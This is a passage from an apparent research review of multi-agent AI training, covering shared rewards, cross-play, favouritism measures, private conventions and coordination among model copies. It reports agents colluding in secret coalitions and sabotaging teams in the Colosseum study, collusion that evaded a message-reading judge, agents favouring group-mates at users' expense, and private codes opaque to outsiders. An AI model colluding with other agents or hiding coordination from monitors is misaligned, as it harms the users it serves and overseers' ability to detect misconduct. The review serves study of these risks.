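After joint training, the tool agent wrote correct search algorithms, and the planning agent checked the results and corrected the final list of moves. This is stronger evidence than the game for the value of practising together, but it doesn't show that the value came from a shared reward. The two training conditions differ in whether an agent had a partner at all, and the reward in the joint condition was only partly shared. It was

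rᵢ = α · r_team + r_own

with α = 1. In their coding task, for example, both agents' rewards include the proportion of hidden tests that the program passes. The coding agent is also scored on its own code, and the testing agent on whether a known correct solution passes the tests it wrote.

The path-finding result also comes from a small model. With the larger Qwen3-8B, joint training raised the share of paths a pair found from 71% to 96%. Gains in coding were smaller still. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, joint training raised the share solved by a pair of the larger models from 28.0% to 33.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base models had less to gain because they had already been trained extensively in programming and mathematics. The grid puzzles probably exaggerate how much a capable model needs team training to work with others.

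Zhao and colleagues also changed what GRPO compares. By the second turn of a task, agents in different attempts have seen different code and messages, so a high score may reflect an easier position. Their method, AT-GRPO, therefore samples a group of four possible moves by one agent from the same position, compares only those, and continues from the best. This makes the comparison fairer, but it requires a useful score after every move, which may not be available in a long project.

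The effect of sharing weights between agents varied by task. On LiveCodeBench, pairs of the smaller model did better with separate weights for the coder and the tester (24.0% against 20.9%). On OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems, they did better with shared weights (39.6% against 35.2%), presumably because both roles involve similar reasoning. Jointly trained agents can thus coordinate well with or without shared weights.

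| | Weights | What the reward counts | New tasks | New partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Separate for each agent | The team's result | Not tested | Not tested |
| Park and colleagues | Separate for each agent and turn | The agent's own answer and everyone's later answers | Logic to mathematics, and the reverse | Teams of three after training in pairs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Shared in one version, separate in another | The team's result and the agent's own | Other benchmarks in the same subjects | Roles swapped within a pair |

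The role swap put each agent in a job it had never practised, so the drop to 6% shows that the agents had specialised. The result is weak evidence about how they would work with new partners. A test of whether agents depend on a particular partner would pair a planning agent from one training run with a tool agent from another.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI has pursued this kind of training for some time but has published few details. It was recruiting a multi-agent research team in 2024, according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*, and Brown called such systems a path to better reasoning that year. In a June 2025 interview, Understanding AI reports, he compared AI systems at the time to cavemen because they worked in isolation and had no civilisation to build on. He thought much existing multi-agent research guided agents too closely to scale. A slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer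 conference showed agents in a strict hierarchy, but the company's newer agents organise themselves to suit the task.

Brown said that multi-agent behaviour was very difficult to train. Developers had trained earlier reasoning models to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. The models seemed to prefer working alone. He attributed the later progress mainly to models becoming more general and more capable, and did not explain what had changed in the training. The earlier models could also run as identical copies, yet they worked together poorly, which suggests that being copies of the same model is not enough to make agents ready to work together.

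How OpenAI calculates the reward is unclear. Brown's description of the training could fit a single score for the whole group, individual scores for helpful contributions, or a mixed reward like that of Zhao and colleagues. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese-language summary of Brown's interview with Patel, 许 adds a warning that highly cooperative agents can use their cooperation on the right task or collectively optimise the wrong reward. This warning concerns agents pursuing a common goal and doesn't specify how training divides the reward among them. According to the same summary, Brown attributes the July attack to the model's misaligned values, not to the use of many agents. If he is right, training agents individually would not have removed the underlying problem, though team training could still have affected how well they acted on those values together.

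### What more agents add

The published results from large groups compare different numbers of agents working on a task. They don't compare models with and without team training, but they do show why developers want agents that can work together. Understanding AI reports that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. Beyond ten, the main benefit was speed. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

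Brown has no evidence that OpenAI needed all 10,000 agents for its work on a famous mathematical question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but testing this would have been too expensive. He gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model most of the rest. According to 许, the agents generated about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. Some of that work was duplicated, and some went into communication.

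Economists describe such losses with a parameter λ, which measures how well a task can be divided. In the usual formula, N workers work N^λ times as fast as one, so a hundred agents would be a hundred times as fast if λ were 1. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, a hundred agents would be 10 to 25 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents 100 to 630 times as fast. Better team training could raise λ by reducing duplicated work, which would make larger groups more attractive.

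Teams may have benefits besides speed. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found in September 2026 that teams scored higher than individual agents on some benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, but the study covered only a few examples.

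### Training partners and outsiders

All of these results measure how well agents complete a task. The experiments that reward a team's result support the claim that agents can learn to coordinate, but they give almost no information about favouritism, because every partner in training belongs to the same team and is rewarded for the same outcome. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only cooperative tasks and leave mixed or competing interests for future work.

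Park and colleagues' debaters learned to make better use of other agents' answers, and this ability carried over to new subjects. Whether it also carries over to new partners remains unknown. If it does, the agents would be more helpful to unfamiliar agents but also easier for them to exploit. The debaters learned to resist wrong answers from partners that were rewarded for being right, but an agent trying to mislead them may give much more convincing wrong answers. Park and colleagues warn that their method could cause harm by enabling malicious agents to collaborate with others.

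Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that lets a team of agents working for one user exchange messages and share a task list. Agents also already deal with one another on behalf of different people. In Project Deal, another Anthropic experiment, 69 employees each had an agent that bought and sold second-hand goods for them. The agents negotiated without consulting their owners on each decision and completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. OpenAI would like its personal assistants, called Dots, to communicate with one another, but a member of the team said in December 2026 that the company was not actively working on it. In a market like Project Deal, a buyer's agent that overpaid to help a seller's agent from its own training group would be cooperating at its user's expense.

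## How cohesion is measured

Suppose a buyer's agent pays a high price to a seller's agent from its own training group. It may be favouring a group-mate, or it may just be bad at bargaining. To tell which, researchers need to know what the agent pays strangers for the same goods, and what it paid both kinds of seller before its team training. Each of the three claims about shared rewards needs its own comparison of this kind.

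### Coordination: the cross-play gap

To measure how much agents depend on familiar partners, researchers train several teams separately with the same method and then swap members between them. The training runs differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Self-play is play with partners from an agent's own run, and cross-play is play with partners from a separate run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) made this contrast prominent. Its simplest example is a game in which two players must pull the same lever out of ten.

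For two-player games, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the calculation. Let J(i, j) be the expected score when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. With S runs:

self-play = (1/S) · Σ J(i, i)

cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) · Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

cross-play gap = self-play − cross-play

If three pairs of coding agents pass 17, 18 and 19 of 20 tests, and the six possible mixed pairs average 11, the gap is 18 − 11 = 7. A gap near zero means that agents do as well with partners from other runs as with their own. A large gap means that they rely on habits that arose by chance in their own run, such as writing dates as text.

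*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports scores for three-player teams in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Teams trained with Other-Play, a method meant to prevent arbitrary habits, scored 23.98 in self-play, while teams made up of one agent from each of three runs scored 17.36, a gap of 6.62. By contrast, the simulated drivers in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. Comparing gaps across tasks requires putting the scores on a common scale. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for total rewards by setting the worst possible total to 0 and the best to 1.

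A small gap can also mean that the agents learned nothing, since two failing teams lose nothing by exchanging members. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides cross-play scores by self-play scores to measure how similar two agents are. When both scores are zero, the ratio is undefined and the paper sets it to 1. This is reasonable for sorting agents into types but would make two failing teams look perfectly compatible. Wolski and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding every version of their training program whose self-play score falls below a threshold, which removed 11 of 22 versions. In one of the remaining versions, three of the eight runs were much weaker. The usual calculation pairs every run with every other, so a few weak runs affect many pairings, and the pairings aren't independent. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in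 only one cross-play pairing per version when they estimate the uncertainty.

Results also depend on which agents count as outsiders. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) separates cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. Runs that differ only in their random seed are barely outsiders to each other. Wolski and colleagues tested whether small differences in programming make partners less compatible and found almost no effect, with an average score of 4.89 within a version and 4.85 across versions, but they tested only one algorithm in one game. Two teams of language models that start from the same base model already share many habits, so a small gap between them is weak evidence of how well either would work with another company's agent.

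### Favouritism: a difference between differences

A favouritism index compares how often an agent helps group-mates and outsiders who make the same request, and subtracts the same difference in the untrained model:

index = (help to group-mates − help to outsiders) after training − (help to group-mates − help to outsiders) before training

Before training, "group-mates" are just the agents that will later share the reward.

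| | Helps group-mates | Helps outsiders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Change | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

In this invented example, training added 0.25. The subtraction is necessary because a model may treat some partners differently even before training. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which each could contribute to a common pool. For five or six of nine pairs of prompts, contributions changed when the models were told they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent".

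Reports should give the rates of help to group-mates and to outsiders alongside the index. Most of the 0.25 here comes from extra help to group-mates. If training had instead left help to group-mates at 0.60 and cut help to outsiders from 0.55 to 0.30, the index would be the same, but outsiders would be much worse off. The index is also noisy because it combines four rates. With 100 independent requests behind each rate, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. Even a narrow interval from a single trained model would describe only that model, so the experiment needs several training runs.

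Existing tests use parts of this calculation. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, places untrained copies of a model in two arbitrarily named groups and has them divide points. Favouritism is the points an agent gives a member of its own group minus the points it gives a member of the other. Chen compares conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether the agents have a history together. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, instead let an agent approach one of two motionless agents, one of its own colour and one of the other, when colour has no bearing on reward. An agent with no preference would choose its own colour half the time. A forced choice reveals slight preferences even in an agent that would help everyone, but if the agent always chooses the same way, the test can't distinguish a slight preference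 from a strong one.

Chen's experiments also show how the test can distort the result. When GPT-4.1 mini lost nothing by giving points, a group label alone produced a difference of 6.23 points out of 10, and ten rounds of history added 0.42. When the model could keep points for itself, the label produced a difference of 1.84 points and history added 3.77. Across models, Chen attributes the small effect of history in the first version to a ceiling, because a label that already directs nearly all the points to one side leaves history little to add. A training study would have the same problem if the untrained model already helped group-mates almost every time. The task's wording also affects the result. Rewriting it in plain prose changed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 to −0.10, though on nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 under all four wordings.

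Agents can have a positive index without preferring their group. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* describes agents that choose partners by visible features that happen to correlate with quality. Group-mates are better partners for an agent whose habits fit theirs, so an agent might help them because it expects more in return. To rule out this explanation, a test must use help that brings the helper no benefit.

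### Cost-bearing: how much an agent will give up

One can measure an agent's willingness to make sacrifices by fixing the gain to another agent, g, and raising the helper's own loss until it refuses. The largest loss it accepts is c*, and the measure of interest is

c*(group-mate) − c*(outsider)

Because language models vary from one attempt to the next, a practical definition of c* is the loss that the agent accepts half the time. Suppose agent A can make four more of B's tests pass by neglecting its own work, and only A's half counts towards A's score. If A accepts losing up to three tests for B but only one for a stranger, C, the difference is two tests.

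Dividing c* by g gives the weight that A's choices imply for another agent's points relative to its own, which is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. This weight can be compared with the one in the training reward. In OpenAI Five's mixed reward, the weight on a group-mate's points relative to the agent's own was about 0.08 at τ = 0.3 and would have been 1 at τ = 1. If agents learned exactly the weights in the reward, an agent trained on a fully shared reward would give up as much as one point for each point a group-mate gained, and nothing for an outsider with no effect on the reward. An agent that also gave up points for outsiders would have learned to be helpful more generally.

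Chen's giving test comes close to this measure, but an agent always loses one point for each point it gives, so the test doesn't find the largest loss an agent would accept. The test also shows that the comparison with outsiders is essential, because the models became more generous overall, as well as more partial, when they had a history. Without a history, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points. With one, all but two models kept at most 2.8.

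Points in a prompt are also a weak substitute for a real loss, because nothing happens to a model that ends up with fewer. A more convincing test would threaten a task the agent was already working on. The agent would also have to believe that only its own result counted.

### Colosseum: measuring action against the rest of the team

Testing whether some agents work together at others' expense requires knowing what the whole team could have achieved. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) establishes this by giving language models tasks in the form of a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). Each agent controls one or more variables, each variable has a finite list of possible values, and a set of functions scores the combinations. The team's objective, F(x), is the sum of these scores for the complete set of choices, x.

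In one task, six agents represent software engineers, and each claims one job or none. The team score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed. It falls when an agent lacks the skills or time for its job, or when two agents claim the same one. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before choosing. Because they choose only once, researchers can compute what the team would have scored if some agents had chosen differently, without running the models again.

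A coalition is a subset of at least two agents that coordinate their choices. Nakamura and colleagues describe a member's objective as a mixture:

(1 − λ) · F(team) + λ · F(coalition)

At λ = 0 the agent works only for the team, and at λ = 1 only for the coalition. An auditor can use λ to describe the agents' behaviour, but the agents don't calculate it.

Regret measures how much better the result could have been. Overall regret is F(x*) − F(x), where x* is the best joint choice, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An individual agent's regret is the additional reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. From these individual values comes the coalition advantage:

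coalition advantage = mean regret outside the coalition − mean regret inside it

If the two coalition members could each have earned 1 more and the other four agents 3 more, the coalition advantage is 2.

Both overall regret and the coalition's own regret are necessary. In a hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies to pursue their own reward. Overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, like that of an honest team, so the hospital's total result alone would not have revealed the problem. But the coalitions' own regret was low, and they usually had an advantage. When the researchers told such coalitions to sabotage the team even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. The coalition advantage alone could miss that sabotage, because the saboteurs lose as well.

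A separate language model, GPT-5.4, rates the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (clear and central to the conversation). The score is the average of its ratings under three sets of instructions, which cover collusion in general, interference with other agents' decisions, and deception or manipulation.

The main experiment covered 19 models. In the control condition, all agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no suggestion that they should collude. In the prompted condition, the pair were told they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward. This reward was a bonus offered in the prompt, and the experiment did not train any agents on a shared reward.

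| Compared with the control condition | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 of 19 models that showed an increase in the unprompted condition are weak evidence, because about half would show one by chance. On average, the private channel raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The judge score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the channel changed what agents wrote more reliably than what they did. Even that change was small, since a score of 1 means only very weak hints of collusion. In one unprompted message that Nakamura and colleagues reproduce, an agent names the job it wants and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. They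 acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

Agents' messages and results did not always match. Some agents running on the model Kimi K2 planned to collude but gained no clear advantage, even when they chose first and better options were available. Claiming authority over the other agents sometimes backfired, because both colluders then went for the same job. With GPT-4.1 mini, by contrast, the private channel raised the coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) across 50 pairs of runs but raised the judge score by only 0.13, so someone monitoring messages could easily have missed the gain. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because its earlier result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

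Three people also rated 36 conversations as a check on the judge. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the people's median rating was 0.67 for collusion in general, 0.37 for interference and 0.42 for manipulation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed less with one another about manipulation than about collusion in general, and the judge matched their consensus about as well as an individual person did.

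Colosseum could test the effects of team training with different agents. In most of its experiments, all the agents are copies of one model, so the coalition's members have the same training as the others. If two agents came from one training group and the other four did not, and all six used the same public channel, a consistent advantage for the two would be evidence that they had learned to act for each other.

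### Coordination without a score

Researchers can also look for coordination in the pattern of agents' choices. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the result is 1 if their choices differ. Neither choice alone gives any information about the result, but the two together determine it and so give one bit. Information available only from the combination is called synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use this framework whenever they claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

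One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's state, V, predicts its own next state better than the agents' separate states, Xₖ, do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive S is a sign of synergy, but a negative S doesn't rule out coordination. If ten agents behave identically and each provides the same one bit of information about the group's next state, S = 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl therefore also measures how well sets of three agents jointly predict the group's next state, and compares the results with data shuffled to destroy any real coordination.

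The agents in the main experiment had to choose ten numbers that added up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The three-agent measure was clearly positive only when the prompt gave agents individual personas and told them to think about what others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between prompts, so more coordination by this measure did not clearly improve results. On the test of S, only 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy depends on combining the groups.

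These measures could help when an auditor has logs but doesn't know what the agents are trying to achieve. But they don't identify who benefits, since sellers fixing a price and engineers dividing up a job could have the same amount of synergy. Riedl varied only prompts, so the results don't show what training on a shared reward would do.

### Separating the reward from everything else

An experiment that isolates the effect of a shared reward would vary four factors independently:

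| Factor | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Each agent receives its own score | Every agent receives the group's average score |
| Shared weights | Separate weights from the same starting model | One set of weights for the group |
| Visible identity | Nothing marks membership | Messages carry the group's name |
| Common task | Members do unrelated jobs | Members do parts of one job |

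There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The overall effect of sharing the reward is the average favouritism index in the eight combinations with a shared reward minus the average in the eight without one. Five training runs per combination would make 80 in total. A smaller version could fix the weights and the task and vary only the reward and visible identity, which needs four combinations. These two factors deserve priority because a shared reward may have little effect on favouritism unless identity is visible.

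An agent can't use a group name to distinguish members from outsiders if everyone it meets has the same one. Training must therefore include outsiders, and agents must meet them equally often in every condition. Hiding the name may not completely hide identity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that when models assess another model's reasoning themselves, they judge it to be highly similar to their own.

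After training, the researchers would freeze the agents' weights and score each agent only on its own work. Each agent would receive the same requests from a group-mate, an agent from another run, an untrained copy and a person. Swapping the group names would help identify the cause of any favouritism. If a stranger using the group's name receives extra help, the agent is responding to the name. If a group-mate still receives extra help under a stranger's name, the agent is responding to something else, such as a familiar writing style.

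Existing studies fill only parts of this design:

| Study | Shared reward in training | Shared weights | Visible identity | Common task | Comparison with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Scores only |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
| Zarov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Through role prompts | Yes | None |
| Köster and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Choice of partner |
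| Chen | No | Yes | Varied | No | Points given |
| Nakamura and colleagues | No | Yes | Prompted coalition only | Yes | Regret inside and outside the coalition |
| Willis and colleagues | No | Strategies from one model | No | Yes | None |

Several other studies change only what agents know about their partners. *The AI in the Mirror* and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* vary how similar a partner appears, and *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses model family names as group labels. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) instead randomises how much agents' rewards depend on one another, and reports that teams form.

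None of these studies compares how groups treat strangers when the groups differ only in whether they were trained on shared or individual rewards. Zhao and colleagues' method would be a practical starting point, because setting α to 0 would remove the team component of the reward without changing each agent's partner or task. Their experiments would also need agents from a second training run to serve as the strangers.

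## Conventions that work only inside the group

Agents from two training runs can fail to work together even when both runs used the same method, task and reward, because each team settles on its own conventions. As with the coding agents' date formats, such a team can look exclusive even if its members treat strangers and group-mates the same way.

### The lever game

In the lever game that Hu and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1.0 and the tenth gives 0.9.

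Two agents trained together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, say the fourth, and match every time. The fourth lever is no better than the other eight, but once the agents have matched on it a few times by chance, training reinforces it. Another pair might settle on the seventh. When separately trained pairs swap members, the new partners match only if both pairs had settled on the same lever. The chance of that is 1/9, so mixed pairs average about 0.11. The tenth lever pays slightly less but is the only one that stands out, so two agents that have not trained together can both pick it when looking for a lever to agree on.

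| Lever the agent pulls | Score with a group-mate | Average score with a stranger trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine, settled by chance | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| The distinctive tenth lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent can count on the 0.9 only if the stranger reasons the same way. If the stranger has settled on one of the other nine levers, an agent that pulls the tenth scores nothing. Ordinary training on a shared reward doesn't lead to the tenth lever, because agents that can practise together score more by agreeing on any of the others.

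An agent that always pulls the fourth lever does the same thing with everyone. Its group-mate gains more from this than a stranger does only because the group-mate pulls the fourth lever too. The cross-play gap is therefore large, at 0.89, even though the agent shows no favouritism.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, relies on symmetry. If someone secretly swapped the labels on two of the nine levers, the game would stay the same. A relabelling that leaves a game unchanged is called a symmetry, and strangers have no basis for choosing between options that a symmetry exchanges. Other-Play therefore trains an agent to do well with a partner whose labels may have changed:

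maximise E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. If both policies choose the fourth lever, relabelling makes the partner equally likely to choose any of the first nine levers, so the expected score is 0.11. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so both choosing it scores 0.9. In practice, the algorithm gives each agent its own random labels at the start of every game.

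Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, a second developer who can't agree on labels beforehand can do no better than to use it too. The two developers still need to agree on the method and know the game's symmetries. Wolski and colleagues found that small programming differences hardly affected Other-Play, but they kept this assumption and varied only how developers might implement the same method, whereas rival companies may not have agreed on one.

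### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi gives agents many more opportunities for private conventions. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and try to play cards in the right order to build a stack of each colour. They can use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of its cards have a certain colour or number. A team scores more if its hints carry extra meaning, such as "play your newest card". The five colours are interchangeable, so which colour carries which message is arbitrary.

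Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. All the agents learned from a fully shared reward. The first method was SAD, a strong existing method, and the other three were variants of it. One added Other-Play, another required agents to predict which of their own cards were safe to play or discard, and the third combined the two.

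| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with their own partners and very badly with agents from other training runs. For example, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Misunderstandings like this can end the game early, because three wrongly played cards end it.

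Card prediction reduced the gap substantially without any relabelling, apparently because it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Other-Play's relabelling of the colours breaks a code in which blue means one thing and red another, but not one in which a hint of any colour has the same secret meaning. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a standard self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with them did not make it a good partner for people.

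### Training without private codes

Later work showed that agents can learn from a shared reward without becoming incompatible with agents they did not train with. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, changed one setting of a standard algorithm, the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions, and many algorithms include a small bonus for it so that agents keep exploring. The researchers raised this bonus during training and afterwards made each agent always take its most probable action.

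| Players in Hanabi | Cross-play score, low bonus | Cross-play score, high bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

The low bonus was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 for five players. Self-play scores stayed above 23 in every case, and the two-player cross-play score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a much more specialised method. The shared reward was the same under both settings, but only the high bonus produced teams that could work well with strangers. A shared reward therefore allows private conventions to form but doesn't guarantee that they will.

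The bonus works because a private code is useful only if the partner follows it reliably. While the partner's behaviour is still fairly random, an agent does better with actions that make sense whatever code the partner uses. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same joint policy, which treats symmetric options alike.

A game from *Off-Belief Learning* shows how a convention can work only inside the group. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. A pair trained together can agree that "on" means cat and earn 10. Another pair may adopt the opposite code, and if Alice from one pair plays with Bob from the other, Bob guesses wrong every time.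 In a large population where both codes are equally common, signalling earns zero on average. Showing the animal earns only 7, but it works with any partner that looks. A shared reward therefore favours a private code over open communication when the code earns more and the partner is always the same.

With a large enough bonus, Alice learned to show the animal. When the penalty for showing it was 8 instead of 3, the method failed. Showing was still the best choice between strangers, with a return of 2, but Bob's behaviour during training was too random to make the penalty worthwhile, so Alice learned to end the game for a return of 1. Similarly, in Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between partners and strangers closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents learned very little.

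### What copies can do without training together

The strangers in the lever game share only the rules, but two copies of a language model also share their weights, and so any preference for a particular word or letter. If the levers were labelled with letters and the model favoured A, two copies could both pull lever A without having trained together.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 language models that the other players were running the same model, showed them a table of payoffs and asked them to maximise their own reward. The copies played once, at the same time, without communicating. The researchers rotated the labels on the actions to reduce order effects. The experiment involved no training on a shared reward, although in some games the payoffs in the prompt gave both players a reason to choose matching actions.

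The scores compare each result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If a is the players' combined payoff, N the payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible payoff and W the worst, the score is

(a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N, and (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N

Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, one earns 3 and the other 2, and these amounts are reversed if both choose B. If their choices differ, they earn nothing. At the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each expects to earn 1.2, for a total of 2.4. Two copies that both choose A earn 5 together, the highest possible total, and score +1. Copies that choose differently earn nothing and score −1.

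Many of the models did better than the equilibrium when matching was useful. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the 11 smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects a copy of itself to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, so cooperation here may not be a sacrifice for the other player.

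Similarity hurt the players when they had to choose different actions. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible result. Two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same role, as when two coding agents both write the parser and neither writes the tests. The two larger commercial models did much better, so the problem can be avoided.

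Success in pairs also didn't carry over well to teams. In games between two teams of two or three agents, with two actions to choose from, the best open-weight models scored only 0.13 when the teams had to coordinate. With three actions, nearly all the models fell below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run these tests on the commercial models because of the expense, so the results may understate what stronger models can do.

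Sinishaw and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the players make partial use of knowing that the other player is a copy. The comparison with equilibrium doesn't establish this, because two copies might choose alike out of shared habits, even if neither knows the other is a copy. Testing the effect of that knowledge would require running the same games without telling the players that they face a copy.

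### Following the majority

Agents can also reach agreement by watching one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in a paper that first appeared as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) and was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Each group started evenly divided between two meaningless options. At each step, the researchers showed one randomly chosen agent a list of the other agents' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The prompt offered no reward and didn't ask them to agree, and the experiment involved no training.

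De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by m, the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [ tanh(βm) + 1 ]

The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so m = 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the majority and chooses at random. With β = 1 it picks the first option about 60% of the time, and with β = 3 about 77%. The same formula describes how atoms align in a simple model of a magnet.

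Full agreement requires a stronger majority force (β) in a larger group. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent departs from the majority with probability of about e^(−2β). At β = 2 this is 1.8%, which produces about one dissenter per round in a group of 50 but 18 in a group of 1,000. The expected number of dissenters is one when β = ½ ln N, where N is the group size. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold for reaching agreement quickly. Below it, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially with group size.

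For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became impractical. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 trials, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit rose steeply with general ability, so current models may well agree in larger groups, but the study doesn't test that.

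De Marzo and colleagues call a group "cohesive" when its members make the same choice. No agent had to help another or give anything up. The prompt described the other agents as "friends", though replacing this with "people" made little difference to the most advanced models. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that such agreement is only "a basic ingredient" and doesn't demonstrate teamwork on harder jobs. He added that in newer work, groups of individually aligned agents settled into harmful collective states through conformity alone, and that reversing the conditions that caused the change did not simply undo it.

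### How group size decides the convention

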